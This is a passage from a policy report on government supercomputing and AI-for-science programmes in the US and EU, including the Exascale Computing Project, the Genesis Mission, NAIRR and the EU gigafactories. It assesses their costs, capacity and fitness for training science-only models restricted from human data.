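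ASCI reached its speed target in 2005, but it was poorly managed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, expected the programme to cost about $5.2 billion from 1996 to 2004. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* found that cost estimates had risen substantially and that officials could hardly tell which of hundreds of milestones the programme had met. The department agreed to track progress better but rejected GAO's call for systematic cost tracking, arguing that research needs some budget flexibility.

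### What the Exascale Computing Project paid for

The Exascale Computing Project ran from 2016 to 2024 with a total budget of $1.81 billion, according to *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024). The money paid for 24 scientific applications, about 70 software products, and hardware research by companies. It did not cover the big computers, which the laboratories ordered separately.

The hardware research had started earlier, between 2011 and 2015, when the department paid companies to work on processors, memory and networks. The project then revived the PathForward name for a larger round. Kothe (2025), the project's former director, reports in *Exascale Computing Project* that the department contributed more than $280 million over four years. Six companies (AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA) covered 40 to 50 percent of the cost, which implies a total of roughly $470 million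 to $560 million.

Companies bidding to build the world's fastest computer have to promise chips they have not yet designed. These contracts paid for the design work first, so the government could see whether the technology was plausible before committing to a machine. The company can sell the results to other customers, so it has a reason to share the cost. All three exascale machines use a Cray network that grew out of this research, and Frontier and El Capitan also use AMD designs that grew out of it.

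The laboratories also bought computers together. In 2014 Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore formed a partnership called CORAL and issued a joint request for bids, which saved the companies work and pooled the laboratories' expertise. Oak Ridge and Livermore chose machines with IBM and NVIDIA chips, while Argonne chose Intel. Having different designs proved valuable when Intel's machine, Aurora, ran into serious trouble.

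Livermore's contracts for El Capitan, the exascale machine for weapons work, are a useful model for buying something that does not exist yet. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) describes a research contract worth up to $105 million and a separate building contract worth up to $523 million. The supplier had to deliver three pilot systems, each closer to the final design, and officials could cancel the full machine if the pilots suggested it would fall too far short. Officials also left part of the design open until after signing, which let them get much better performance at the same price.

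A contract for a restricted AI model could follow the same steps, with small models as the pilots. The government could then compare scores from models of several sizes to see whether the approach improves with scale before paying for the largest run.

GAO was much more critical of how officials had decided to buy El Capitan. The contractor that runs Livermore did the analysis of alternatives, although department policy required someone independent to do it. GAO found that the agency had settled on a new supercomputer before the analysis, and that the selection criteria appeared to favour that option. Laboratories have an interest in getting faster computers, so a government should have someone else assess whether its AI programme needs a new one.

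### Writing the applications alongside the hardware

Most of the exascale machines' speed comes from graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once, but many existing scientific programs had been written for ordinary processors. The project therefore paid scientists to rewrite their software while companies were still designing the chips. The scientists gave the companies small test programs that imitated the real ones, which the companies used to find weak points in their designs.

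The project had four formal targets. The results below are Kothe's final figures.

| What the project measured | Needed to pass | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Applications performing at least 50 times better on a set problem | 6 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Other applications able to run a new, demanding problem | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Points for getting software products into use with other software and machines | 34 of 68 | 63.5 of 68 |
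| Development milestones completed by companies | 214 of 267 | 267 of 267 |

Outside experts reviewed each application's result before the federal project director approved it. Diachin reports gains of 70 to 3,467 times for the first nine applications to pass the 50-fold target.

That target was easier than it sounds. Sequoia, one of the fastest US machines when the project began, had a peak speed of about 2 × 10^16 operations a second. Frontier, the first exascale machine, is about 60 times as fast, so a program could have met the target by speeding up only as much as the hardware did. Even that was an achievement, given how much software the teams had to rewrite. The gains of several hundred times must have come partly from better methods.

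A programme for restricted AI could borrow these tests, but it should either set the improvement target well above what newer chips alone would deliver or measure progress with a fixed amount of computing.

### How late the machines were

| Machine | Planned | What happened | Measured speed (10^18 operations a second) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 2021 | Fastest in the world in May 2022; open to all project teams in April 2023 | 1.19 | About 38,000 from AMD |
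| Aurora, Argonne | 2018, then 2021, then 2023 | Open to researchers in January 2025 | 1.01 | 63,744 from Intel |
| El Capitan, Livermore | September 2023, before moving to secret work by March 2024 | Fastest in the world in November 2024 | 1.74 | About 44,500 from AMD |

Aurora was by far the most delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* explains that Intel dropped the processor line planned for the original machine, then had trouble manufacturing the replacement. The redesign did make Aurora more than five times as fast as the version planned for 2018. Researchers have used it to study how viruses evolve, how air flows around aircraft and how fusion plasmas behave, according to *Aurora's First Year* by ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs it.

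Late machines delayed the software project too. It needed two three-month extensions, which cost about $58 million, because teams could not test their programs at full scale. The project still finished within its approved budget and schedule because it had reserves for such problems. A government planning a large AI model should hold similar reserves or avoid depending on an unfinished machine.

### What the project's leaders would change

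A closing review in April 2024 found that the project had met all its targets. Kothe thinks, however, that formal project rules designed for construction added perhaps 10 percent to cost and time, and that preparing for each review took the leaders away from other work for two or three months. Changing the plan also took a lot of paperwork. Diachin counts 366 formal change requests.

The project also largely missed the rise of AI. Kothe estimates that it spent less than 5 percent of its money on AI, and says it took six months to persuade the sponsors to start any formal work in the area. The project's statement of purpose dated from 2016, and people treated it as "set in stone".

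This is a difficulty for science-only AI, where the government wants one part of the plan, the rule against human data, to be very hard to change. It could put that rule in the founding agreement and let managers choose the model design, chips and scientific problems. If every change needs the same approval, managers will either miss new methods or get used to asking for exceptions, including exceptions to the rule against human data.

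The Exascale Computing Project ended without a successor. Diachin reports that only about half of the application teams kept at least half of their previous funding, and that the project lost key staff because of uncertainty about the future. ECMWF had to retrain its weather model within months of launching it, so if an AI programme lost its team at the end of the first contract, its model would probably become useless fairly soon.

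### Would these machines suit AI training?

Simulations of weapons or reactors usually need numbers stored in 64 bits, because small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. AI training can use numbers stored in far fewer bits, which chips process faster. Aurora performs about 1 × 10^18 operations a second on a 64-bit test, and 11.6 × 10^18 on a test that mixes 64-bit and shorter numbers.

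At that speed, a training run as large as Evo 2's (2.25 × 10^24 FLOP) would take about 54 hours on all of Aurora. The frontier-scale run estimated earlier for mid-2026 (2.5 × 10^27 FLOP) would take nearly seven years, compared with about 11 weeks at the largest known company site. Real training could well be slower than the test.

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan have about 146,000 main chips in total, none faster than an H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The company site has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, at least ten times the AI capacity of all three machines together. Company clusters mostly use NVIDIA chips or, at Google, Google's own. Much AI software is written for those chips first, so a team using Aurora or Frontier may have to adapt it.

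Sharing is a bigger obstacle than chip type. Laboratories award time on these machines by application, usually for a year, and users then queue to run jobs that last hours or perhaps a day. By the end of 2023, the Exascale Computing Project's teams had together used about 10.1 million node-hours on Frontier (a node is one of the machine's roughly 9,400 units), equal to about 45 days of the whole machine. A three-month training run on the full machine would use twice as much and shut out everyone else.

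A training run can be done on a machine with a queue because it can save its progress and resume later. But a run that gets the machine one day a week takes seven times as long, and its developers can't easily fix problems while they wait. Scientists also want to use a finished model at any hour, so a machine with reserved capacity suits them better than one with a queue.

A training run like Evo 2's would take about three weeks on a tenth of Aurora, which a laboratory could reserve without much disruption, but a frontier-scale run would need its own machine.

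For that machine, the government could buy or rent chips that AI companies already order in huge numbers, so it would not have to create a market the way ASCI did. Kothe opposes leaving development to the market and argues that contracts like PathForward matter "now more than ever" because of AI and quantum computing. That argument seems strongest for hardware that AI companies have little use for, such as chips with fast 64-bit arithmetic. A restricted model trained on simulations would still depend on such hardware to generate its data.

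### Partnership machines

The Department of Energy has recently turned to deals in which companies supply computers to its laboratories and share their use. The Genesis Mission's platform will run partly on these machines.

| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Announced size or current status | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Running since November 2026 | Partnership |
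| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD and HPE | In preparation | Successor to Frontier, and part of the same AMD deal as Lux |
| Equinox | Argonne | Oracle and NVIDIA | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips | Partnership |
| Solstice | Argonne | Oracle and NVIDIA | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips | Partnership |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Dell and NVIDIA | In preparation | Laboratory system for many users |

Lux, the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD, entered the world ranking at number 14, according to Roach (2026) in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer and says its uses range from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. Researchers are already preparing for Discovery, much as the exascale teams did for Frontier. *UD team tapped to push next-gen supercomputer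 to its limits* (UDaily, 2026) describes the role of a team at the University of Delaware.

When the Department of Energy announced the AMD deal in October 2025, an official said the government would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The department's slides list Equinox and Solstice as partnerships but give no ownership terms for them.

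These deals can bring in new chips quickly. AMD and the department announced Lux about a year before it opened, while Aurora took almost ten years from announcement to general use. The government also avoids paying the full price upfront, but it gives up some control. A company that owns the hardware may want it back for paying customers when a public training run needs it.

Of these machines, only Solstice has an announced size anywhere near frontier scale. At 25 percent utilisation, all 100,000 of its chips would need well over a year for the 2026 frontier run, and a partner would presumably want its share of the time. Equinox could finish a run like Evo 2's in about five days. Any agreement to train a restricted model on such a machine should guarantee a set number of chips for a continuous period, because a promised share of the year's computing time could leave the run waiting.

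### NAIRR and CalCompute

The other kind of public computing scheme aims to help researchers who cannot afford AI chips. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan to give US researchers access to computers, data and training through a single system. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Its proposal included at least one machine able to train a trillion-parameter model.

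The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using government computers and contributions from companies, including $30 million from NVIDIA and $20 million from Microsoft. Researchers and teachers apply with a short description of their project, and reviewers match successful applicants to a suitable machine. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years, which would pay for coordination but not for a large new computer. A bill called the CREATE AI Act, reintroduced in Congress the same year, would establish NAIRR permanently in law.

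Even the full plan would not pay for a frontier-scale model. It comes to about $430 million a year, compared with at least $7 billion a year for the frontier project costed earlier, and NAIRR would divide its computing among thousands of people. The plan could pay for several models of the size used in biology if reviewers were willing to give a few teams very large shares.

California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. It was first proposed in an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, then included in SB 53, which was signed into law in September 2025. The law calls for a 14-member group to design a public cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. The law does not specify how many chips the cluster should have, and it leaves the group to propose who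 may use the cluster.

### Do any of them restrict the model?

None of these schemes forbids models from learning about people. The Exascale Computing Project mostly paid for simulations, which contain little information about people, but that was a result of the science it chose. A machine reserved for science can still be used to train models on human writing. Argonne, for example, plans to use Aurora to train AuroraGPT, a language model for science that draws on fields from biology to chemistry.

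NAIRR's task force recommended checking proposals for risks to privacy and civil rights, and under SB 53, CalCompute should support safe and ethical AI. Because both rules are about harm, a psychology model trained on properly anonymised interviews could easily meet them, even though it would break the most basic rule of a science-only programme.

The government could add a restriction fairly easily on a machine it controls. The laboratory already decides who gets time and connects the storage and the network, so it could require an approved list of datasets before granting hours, then check the files each training job reads. Few outside auditors get that kind of access to a company's cluster. On a partnership machine, the rule would cover only the public share of the time unless the company also accepted it for its own share.

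## Running a programme through national laboratories: the US Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up research with AI, run mainly by the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. Under the order, the department leads the programme and works with the White House science office (Babin, 2025). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs it. The programme has much of what a government would need to build large science-only AI, including public data, computers and laboratories, but it has no general rule against models learning about people.

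### What the order requires and how the parts fit together

The order requires the department to build an AI platform on federal scientific data and use it to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The department also had to list at least 20 scientific challenges and, within 270 days, show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no money for this work. Its requirements leave the department free to use science-only models, general-purpose models or both.

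The whole system is called the American Science and Security Platform. Within it, the American Science Cloud stores data and models and distributes them to researchers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which Argonne leads, builds models for use across several sciences. Automated laboratories run experiments with robots. Through a separate Genesis Mission Consortium, companies supply computing and AI models in return for access to the department's data, expertise and facilities.

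Chemists who want a strong magnet that uses less of a scarce metal could take past measurements from the cloud, adapt a ModCon model to them on a laboratory computer, and have the model propose a few hundred alloys. Robots would make and test the most promising ones, and the results would go back to the cloud for the next round of training. No step in this loop requires a model trained on human writing, though an agent built on one would be a convenient way to run it.

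The loop requires data in a consistent form. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the mission would have to prepare data "discipline by discipline". Almost a year later, he said that a huge amount of this work remained (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A restricted programme would benefit most from this work because it depends most on measurements.

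In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges, ranging from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the Manhattan Project had only one goal. IFP also found that the department drew most of the challenges from work already under way at the laboratories, and advised the department to choose a handful.

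### Where the money came from and went

The first awards came on 10 December 2025 and were worth over $320 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). ModCon got $30 million and the American Science Cloud $40 million. That left about $250 million for 14 robotics projects and 37 awards for data and models, an average of roughly $5 million each. Some of these awards came from programmes that had opened in 2024, before the mission existed.

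In March the Department of Energy invited applications for another $293 million. *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) lists Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* that more than 5,000 proposals arrived, a record for the department.

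The Department of Energy selected 278 projects in July, about one in every 18 proposals. Universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest, a three-year, $60 million project, aims to make nuclear facilities faster to build and cheaper to run. If the other 277 were all Phase I awards, the July selections were worth roughly $200 million to $270 million in total. The department could still withdraw any selection before signing an agreement.

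On 8 October the Department of Energy announced 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. Even if every Phase I project received the minimum award, the July and October selections would total about $360 million, more than the $293 million on offer. The department therefore seems to have found extra money or to be counting on later budgets.

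| Date | Amount | Source | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $265 million | Congress | New appropriations: $150 million for civilian AI for science, $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency |
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | Department of Energy | Awards, partly paid from the July 2025 money |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Department of Energy | Money offered to applicants |
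| July 2026 | Roughly $200–270 million (estimate) | Department of Energy | 278 selected projects |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | More than 15 agencies | Commitments, some for future years |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Consortium members | Pledges, many of them goods and services |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Department of Energy | 12 Phase II awards |

These sums overlap, so adding up the column would count some money twice.

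### What the $5 billion covers

Press reports often connect the $5 billion to the 278 projects. Skinner (2026) describes the awards as "sharing up to $5 billion", and Stan (2026) makes a similar connection in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Dividing $5 billion among 278 projects would give an average of $18 million each, more than the maximum Phase II award and at least 24 times the Phase I maximum.

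The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the money as commitments by more than 15 federal agencies. Their contributions include research awards, calls for proposals, datasets and facilities. Skinner lists some of the amounts. The National Science Foundation is giving $400 million over four years to 20 laboratories that researchers can program remotely, $83 million to data centres for science, and $100 million for new AI datasets. The defence department planned to contribute over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion in 2027.

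Those items total about $2.1 billion, well over half of it for a financial year that had not yet begun. An agency can also meet a commitment by relabelling work it would have funded anyway. The only money Congress clearly added for this kind of work is the $265 million from July 2025, about a twentieth of the headline figure.

The Department of Energy (2026) lists the partners' pledges as computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. Wilkinson reports that industry commitments had reached $2.5 billion by November. A laboratory can't pay a chemist with computing credits, and it can usually spend them only on the donor's products, so these pledges are worth less to the mission than the same amount in cash.

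### What Congress has agreed to

For the 2027 financial year, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate the mission. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the money would support the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers and some quantum research. The money was to come from funds that Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects.

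Both chambers rejected the request. In November a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. No final budget had passed by late November, and a stopgap law was funding the department at 2026 levels until 11 December.

Suresh Garimella, who chairs the department's advisory subcommittee on the mission, asks for much more in the Washington Examiner article *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026). Garimella wants the full $1.2 billion in 2027 and at least $3 billion a year from 2028. An annual budget of $3 billion is less than half the yearly cost of the frontier-scale project estimated earlier, and the mission would have to divide it among all its challenges.

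The mission also has no law of its own. The GENESIS Act, a House bill published on 2 December 2025 (Congress, 2025), would give the executive order the force of law. It went to the House science committee, and PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act* lists no activity since. Without a law, a later president can revoke the order. The three-year awards announced in October 2026 will still be running when the next president takes office in January 2029, and a model that needs regular retraining would have to last much longer than that. Gil has asked for a bipartisan law as well as more money.

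### How many of the projects train science-only models?

The table below sorts nine projects by whether they are science-only or general-purpose, using summaries from the department and announcements from Iowa State University's *Professors Rosati and Dean Awarded DOE Genesis Mission Grant*, William & Mary (2026), LSU (2026) and Princeton University (2026). Neither the department nor the universities use these labels, but their project descriptions usually give a good clue.

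| Project and participants | What the team will train or build | Probable type |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear collisions: MIT, Iowa State, Brookhaven | A foundation model, from over 300 petabytes of collision data | Science-only |
| Particle physics: William & Mary and three national laboratories | Foundation models for experiments on the building blocks of matter | Science-only |
| Radioactive decay: LSU, Oak Ridge, Kentucky | A model of gamma-ray energies, from measurements and simulations | Science-only |
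| RNA: University of California San Diego | Models trained on a database of RNA structures five times its present size | Science-only |
| Enzymes: University of Washington | Tools that predict and design working enzymes | Science-only |
| Water: Argonne, Princeton | Forecasts of groundwater, soil moisture and rivers | Science-only |
| Particle accelerators: Lawrence Berkeley | A shared platform that designs and runs accelerators | Unclear |
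| Geothermal energy: University of California Irvine | Several AI agents that reason about underground reservoirs | General-purpose |
| ModCon: Argonne | "Self-improving" models for many sciences | Mixed |

Six of the nine projects look science-only, but the nine are not a random sample, and physics departments are particularly likely to announce this sort of project. Some descriptions are too vague to classify. Duke University's *Trinity Teams Receive DOE Genesis Mission Awards to Advance AI*, for example, describes AI tools for studying extreme matter and responding to rare cosmic events. These tools could be small specialised networks or general-purpose agents.

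The sample shows that physicists and biologists will propose restricted models even when no rule requires it, because collision records and RNA structures are the right data for their problems. IFP likewise concludes that off-the-shelf language models won't be enough for the mission and that many of the challenges need purpose-built models.

Every team can nevertheless use general-purpose AI. The department gives award winners access to agent software, AI models from its industry partners, and computing at the laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA are among the companies that have signed agreements with the department. Under the contract clauses set out earlier, a physicist could use a general-purpose model to write the training code, but not to generate the training data or judge the results.

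Free access also affects which projects get done. A team can start using a partner's model on the first day, while a science-only model may need months of data preparation before it is usable. On a nine-month award, many teams will sensibly choose the partner's model. A government that wants restricted models would have to offer longer awards for them or make restriction a condition of funding.

### Can anyone measure a doubling of research productivity?

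The mission's overall target is to double the productivity and impact of US science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7.2 percent a year.

Productivity is output divided by cost, so the department needs a measure of scientific output, and it has not settled on one. Counting papers would be a poor measure because AI makes papers much easier to write. The wording of the goal also varies. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports a target for productivity and impact, while the White House announcement of July 2026 refers to doubling research output. These goals differ because a country could double its output by spending twice as much, without any gain in productivity.

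Economic growth, the obvious alternative measure, would hardly reflect even a very large improvement in the Office of Science's laboratories. In the formula by Jones and Summers, doubling the return on research at the same spending doubles the growth that research produces, from 1.8 to 3.6 percent a year on their generous baseline. But the Office of Science provides only about 1 percent of US research spending. Much of the benefit would also arrive after the ten years were up, given the long delay that Fieldhouse and Mertens found.

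When asked in Congress how to judge the mission, Gil named computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. All four can be measured, but the department could improve the first two just by buying chips and cleaning up data. The models' ability to solve problems is much closer to what the public is paying for.

Some narrower targets are easier to check. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil promises quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. The nuclear energy challenge aims to halve reactor delivery times and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent. If these things happen, someone will still have to work out how much AI contributed.

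The department could better estimate the awards' effect by comparing what teams that just won an award achieve over the next few years with what teams that just missed one achieve. It received more than 5,000 proposals and made so few awards that many teams must have narrowly missed out. For the estimate to be fair, outside scientists would have to judge the results without knowing who had won.

### Did the mission take money from other research?

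In late 2025, before the first awards, the department created separate offices for AI and fusion. Cho reported fears among physicists that the Office of Science could shrink to cover only the research that was left over.

*The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026) contains the most detailed complaint. Nuclear physics had a budget of $866 million, but running its facilities took more than half, and research grants fell 18 percent to about $196 million. Researchers expected Genesis to take a further 10 percent of every Office of Science programme's budget. They calculated that this would leave no money to renew the third of ordinary grants due to expire.

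Almeida writes for a company that sells grant-finding software and cites no budget document for these figures, so they may be unreliable, but they are consistent with one another. Ten percent of $866 million is about $87 million, and renewing a third of the grants would cost about $65 million. If the whole 10 percent came out of grants, nothing would be left for renewals.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Gil did tell Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

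The shortage arose even though Congress increased the Office of Science's budget. Physics Today reports that the office received 1.9 percent more for 2026, with computing research getting the largest percentage increase (7.7 percent). According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, nuclear research received the office's largest increase in dollars, $62 million. These increases could be consistent with the shortage, because a programme's total budget can rise while its grants fall if more of the money goes to running facilities or to Genesis.

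The department almost certainly moved some existing money into the mission. The December awards and the March call came to about $613 million. Even if all $265 million of the new appropriations went into them, nearly $350 million had to come from elsewhere, while the office's total budget had grown by only about $160 million. The comparison is rough, since the department may pay for some projects over several years and had already planned some of the AI work. But IFP also found that most of the funding came from regular budgets. The department's call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), lists nuclear physics among the seven participating programmes.

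Some of the money returns to the same fields. The MIT and LSU projects, for example, both pay nuclear physicists. But a cut in ordinary nuclear grants still changes what nuclear physicists can work on. A group that measures rare isotopes may lose its grant while a group that trains a model on old measurements gains one, which would leave fewer new measurements for training later models.

The administration's 2027 budget request would have made this worse. It proposed cutting biological and environmental research by 54 percent and closing a facility that measures the atmosphere, while asking for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and quantum work. The weather agencies' experience suggests that a programme for science-only AI should do roughly the opposite.

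### Could the laboratories build a large science-only model?

The first year shows that the US government can organise AI research quickly. It selected 278 projects eight months after the executive order, and the number of applications suggests that many scientists want to do the work. The laboratories also have data that companies lack, and enough computing power for a model the size of Evo 2.

The government has not yet tried to build one very large science-only model. The department's awards since December 2025 total roughly $700 million, divided among about 350 projects. The same money would have covered five or six of the biology-sized projects costed earlier. A Phase I team that spent its entire $750,000 on rented chips, leaving nothing for staff, could afford about 15 percent of Evo 2's final training run. Time on laboratory computers helps, but nine months is very short to prepare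 data, run small experiments and then train a large model.

Spreading the money may have been right for the first year, when nobody knew which sciences would benefit most. It also gave universities across the country a stake in the mission, which should help when Gil asks Congress for more money. IFP warns that narrowing the list will anger the laboratories that lose out and the members of Congress who represent them. That is a serious obstacle to building a large model, because most of the money would have to go to one team.

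The mission also hasn't shown that public laboratories can match companies at building models. IFP notes that industry has led the development of scientific AI so far, and advises the department to ask what a new public model would add before paying for it. Such a model could, for example, come with a guarantee that it had never learned about people, but the department has not asked for that. The gap is clearer at frontier scale, where $700 million would cover only about 2 or 3 percent of the estimated cost.

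The department could try a larger project under the existing rules. The first Phase I projects should finish in the spring of 2027, and successful teams can then compete for Phase II awards. The department could require the teams building physics models to report how much their scores improve with model size. If the improvement is steady, the department could combine the best groups into one project of about $100 million, with the restriction written into the main articles of the agreement. Brookhaven would be a natural place to start because it already takes part in both the MIT and the William & Mary projects.

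## Comparing state programmes in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and China

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and China also have state programmes for AI in science. As with the US Genesis Mission, none appears to have a general rule against general-purpose models or data about people. The programmes differ much more in who makes the decisions, how much new money they provide, what hardware it pays for and what models they produce. A government that wants a restricted model can use these differences to see where a restriction would fit.

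The programmes start with unequal computing resources. According to the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, while the US has 75 percent and China 15 percent.

### RAISE, the EU's virtual institute

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) grew out of a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to create a "CERN for AI". It links existing laboratories through grants and has none of its own. The Commission decides what the grants are for, with help from a secretariat and an academic advisory board. It invited applications to join the board in 2026.

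The pilot has €108 million from Horizon Europe. Science|Business (2025) lists €28 million for networks of laboratories, €30 million for doctoral training, €32 million for laboratory automation and €30 million for foundation models. These add up to €120 million rather than €108 million, probably because the foundation-model call belongs to the 2025 budget, where the applicants' slides *AI in Science RAISE 2026* place it. At $1.15 to the euro, €30 million would pay for a quarter to a third of the biology-sized project costed earlier, and the call covers materials, climate, pollution and agriculture.

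RAISE is also small compared with what the EU already spends on AI for science. Horizon Europe provided about €700 million in 2025, and the Commission hopes to double the yearly figure by 2028. Nathan Benaich, an investor who spoke at the launch, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI are "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Others complained that projects funded under the 2026–27 programme might not start until 2028 or 2029.

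CORDIS's foundation-model call, *AI Foundation models in science (GenAI4EU) (RIA)*, comes fairly close to describing a restricted model. It suggests training a model on data from one scientific field and then adapting it to several tasks in that field. But it doesn't stop applicants from starting with a general-purpose model or adding data about people. One suggested use is forecasting migration caused by climate change, which depends on how people make decisions.

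The call also asks teams to release their models openly, with the source code and, where possible, the training data. A restricted version should probably still ask for open data, so that anyone could check it for human text, but drop the open weights, which would make limits on use very hard to enforce.

Other RAISE calls define their scope by purpose. CORDIS's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science (RAISE pilot)* limits proposals to AI in science, a condition that a chemistry assistant built on a general-purpose model would meet. According to the applicants' slides, the Commission does not want a materials project led by AI specialists instead of materials scientists, but this does not exclude general-purpose models.

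In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute as well. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) names Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Sanofi, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers as the first to pledge support. Contributions can be AI models, computing time, software licences or data, so their cash value is hard to judge. As in the Genesis Mission, free access to companies' models favours general-purpose AI.

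CERN and Mistral announced their physics model under the same initiative. The Commission also opened the RAISE Hub, a website where researchers can find data, computers and collaborators, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026).

Two other EU plans may suit science-only AI better. The Commission has set aside €65 million for open databases of genes, proteins and published findings (The Brussels Times, *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities*, 2026). This is more than twice the budget of the foundation-model call, and the gene and protein records would be useful to a restricted model. The EU's next research programme, which starts in 2028, is also expected to include a large project on new kinds of AI. Commission official Liviu Stirbat told the launch conference that the project would move beyond language models to "physics based, or science-based AI". There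 were few details at the time, but the project would be the natural place for a restriction.

### AI factories and gigafactories

RAISE relies on computers provided by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) counts 12 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help. EU-funded research projects can get priority on these machines without a second scientific review.

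The most powerful AI factory machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the AI capacity of about 24,000 H100s. At 25 percent utilisation, the whole machine could finish a training run like Evo 2's in about four and a half days. It would need about 13 years to finish the frontier-scale run estimated earlier for mid-2026.

The EU therefore wants up to seven much larger sites, called gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) calls for four medium sites, each growing from the capacity of at least 25,000 H100s to 75,000, and three large ones, each growing from 40,000 to 100,000. Companies would build and run the sites, and public bodies would promise to buy computing time for five years after each one opens. This is pull funding, since a consortium gets nothing until its machine passes an audit, but the money buys computing time rather than a scientific model.

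The advertised total is €30 billion. The table shows how little of it the EU has firmly committed.

| Part of the €30 billion | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Committed |
| Member states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Must match the EU's money |
| EU, second phase | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget for 2028 onwards |
| Member states, second phase | About €4 billion | Must match whatever the EU pays |
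| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) makes the same point about the first row. If the states match it, the committed public money comes to €2 billion, a fifteenth of the headline figure. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 10^27 FLOP, or two fifths of the compute for the 2026 frontier run, even if all seven sites' public computing time went to one model.

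The EU's payments also can't exceed 17 percent of what a site spends on computing equipment. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the maximum of €1 billion, but EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Some sites may therefore receive less.

Scientists will have to share the public time with other users. At first, half of the public time at medium sites and 40 percent at large ones will go to ready-to-use AI services, such as hosted models, document analysis and translation. EuroHPC expects these services to appeal mainly to public administrations and small companies. The hosted models may be commercial or open, and most are likely to be general-purpose.

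A restricted project would also have trouble getting a long uninterrupted run. Under the tender, operators would give very large training jobs a single block of chips only on a "best-efforts" basis. Even a complete large gigafactory would need just over three years for the 2026 frontier run, and other customers will be using most of it. An Evo 2-sized run would need the whole site for only about a day, so models of that size are much more realistic.

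The tender's requirement to screen users could help enforce a restriction. Operators must screen every user, including customers of any cloud company that resells the site's capacity, and a public body will monitor the results. The screening is meant to protect security, but EuroHPC could also check the training data of projects that use public computing time to train restricted models, without having to apply that check to commercial users.

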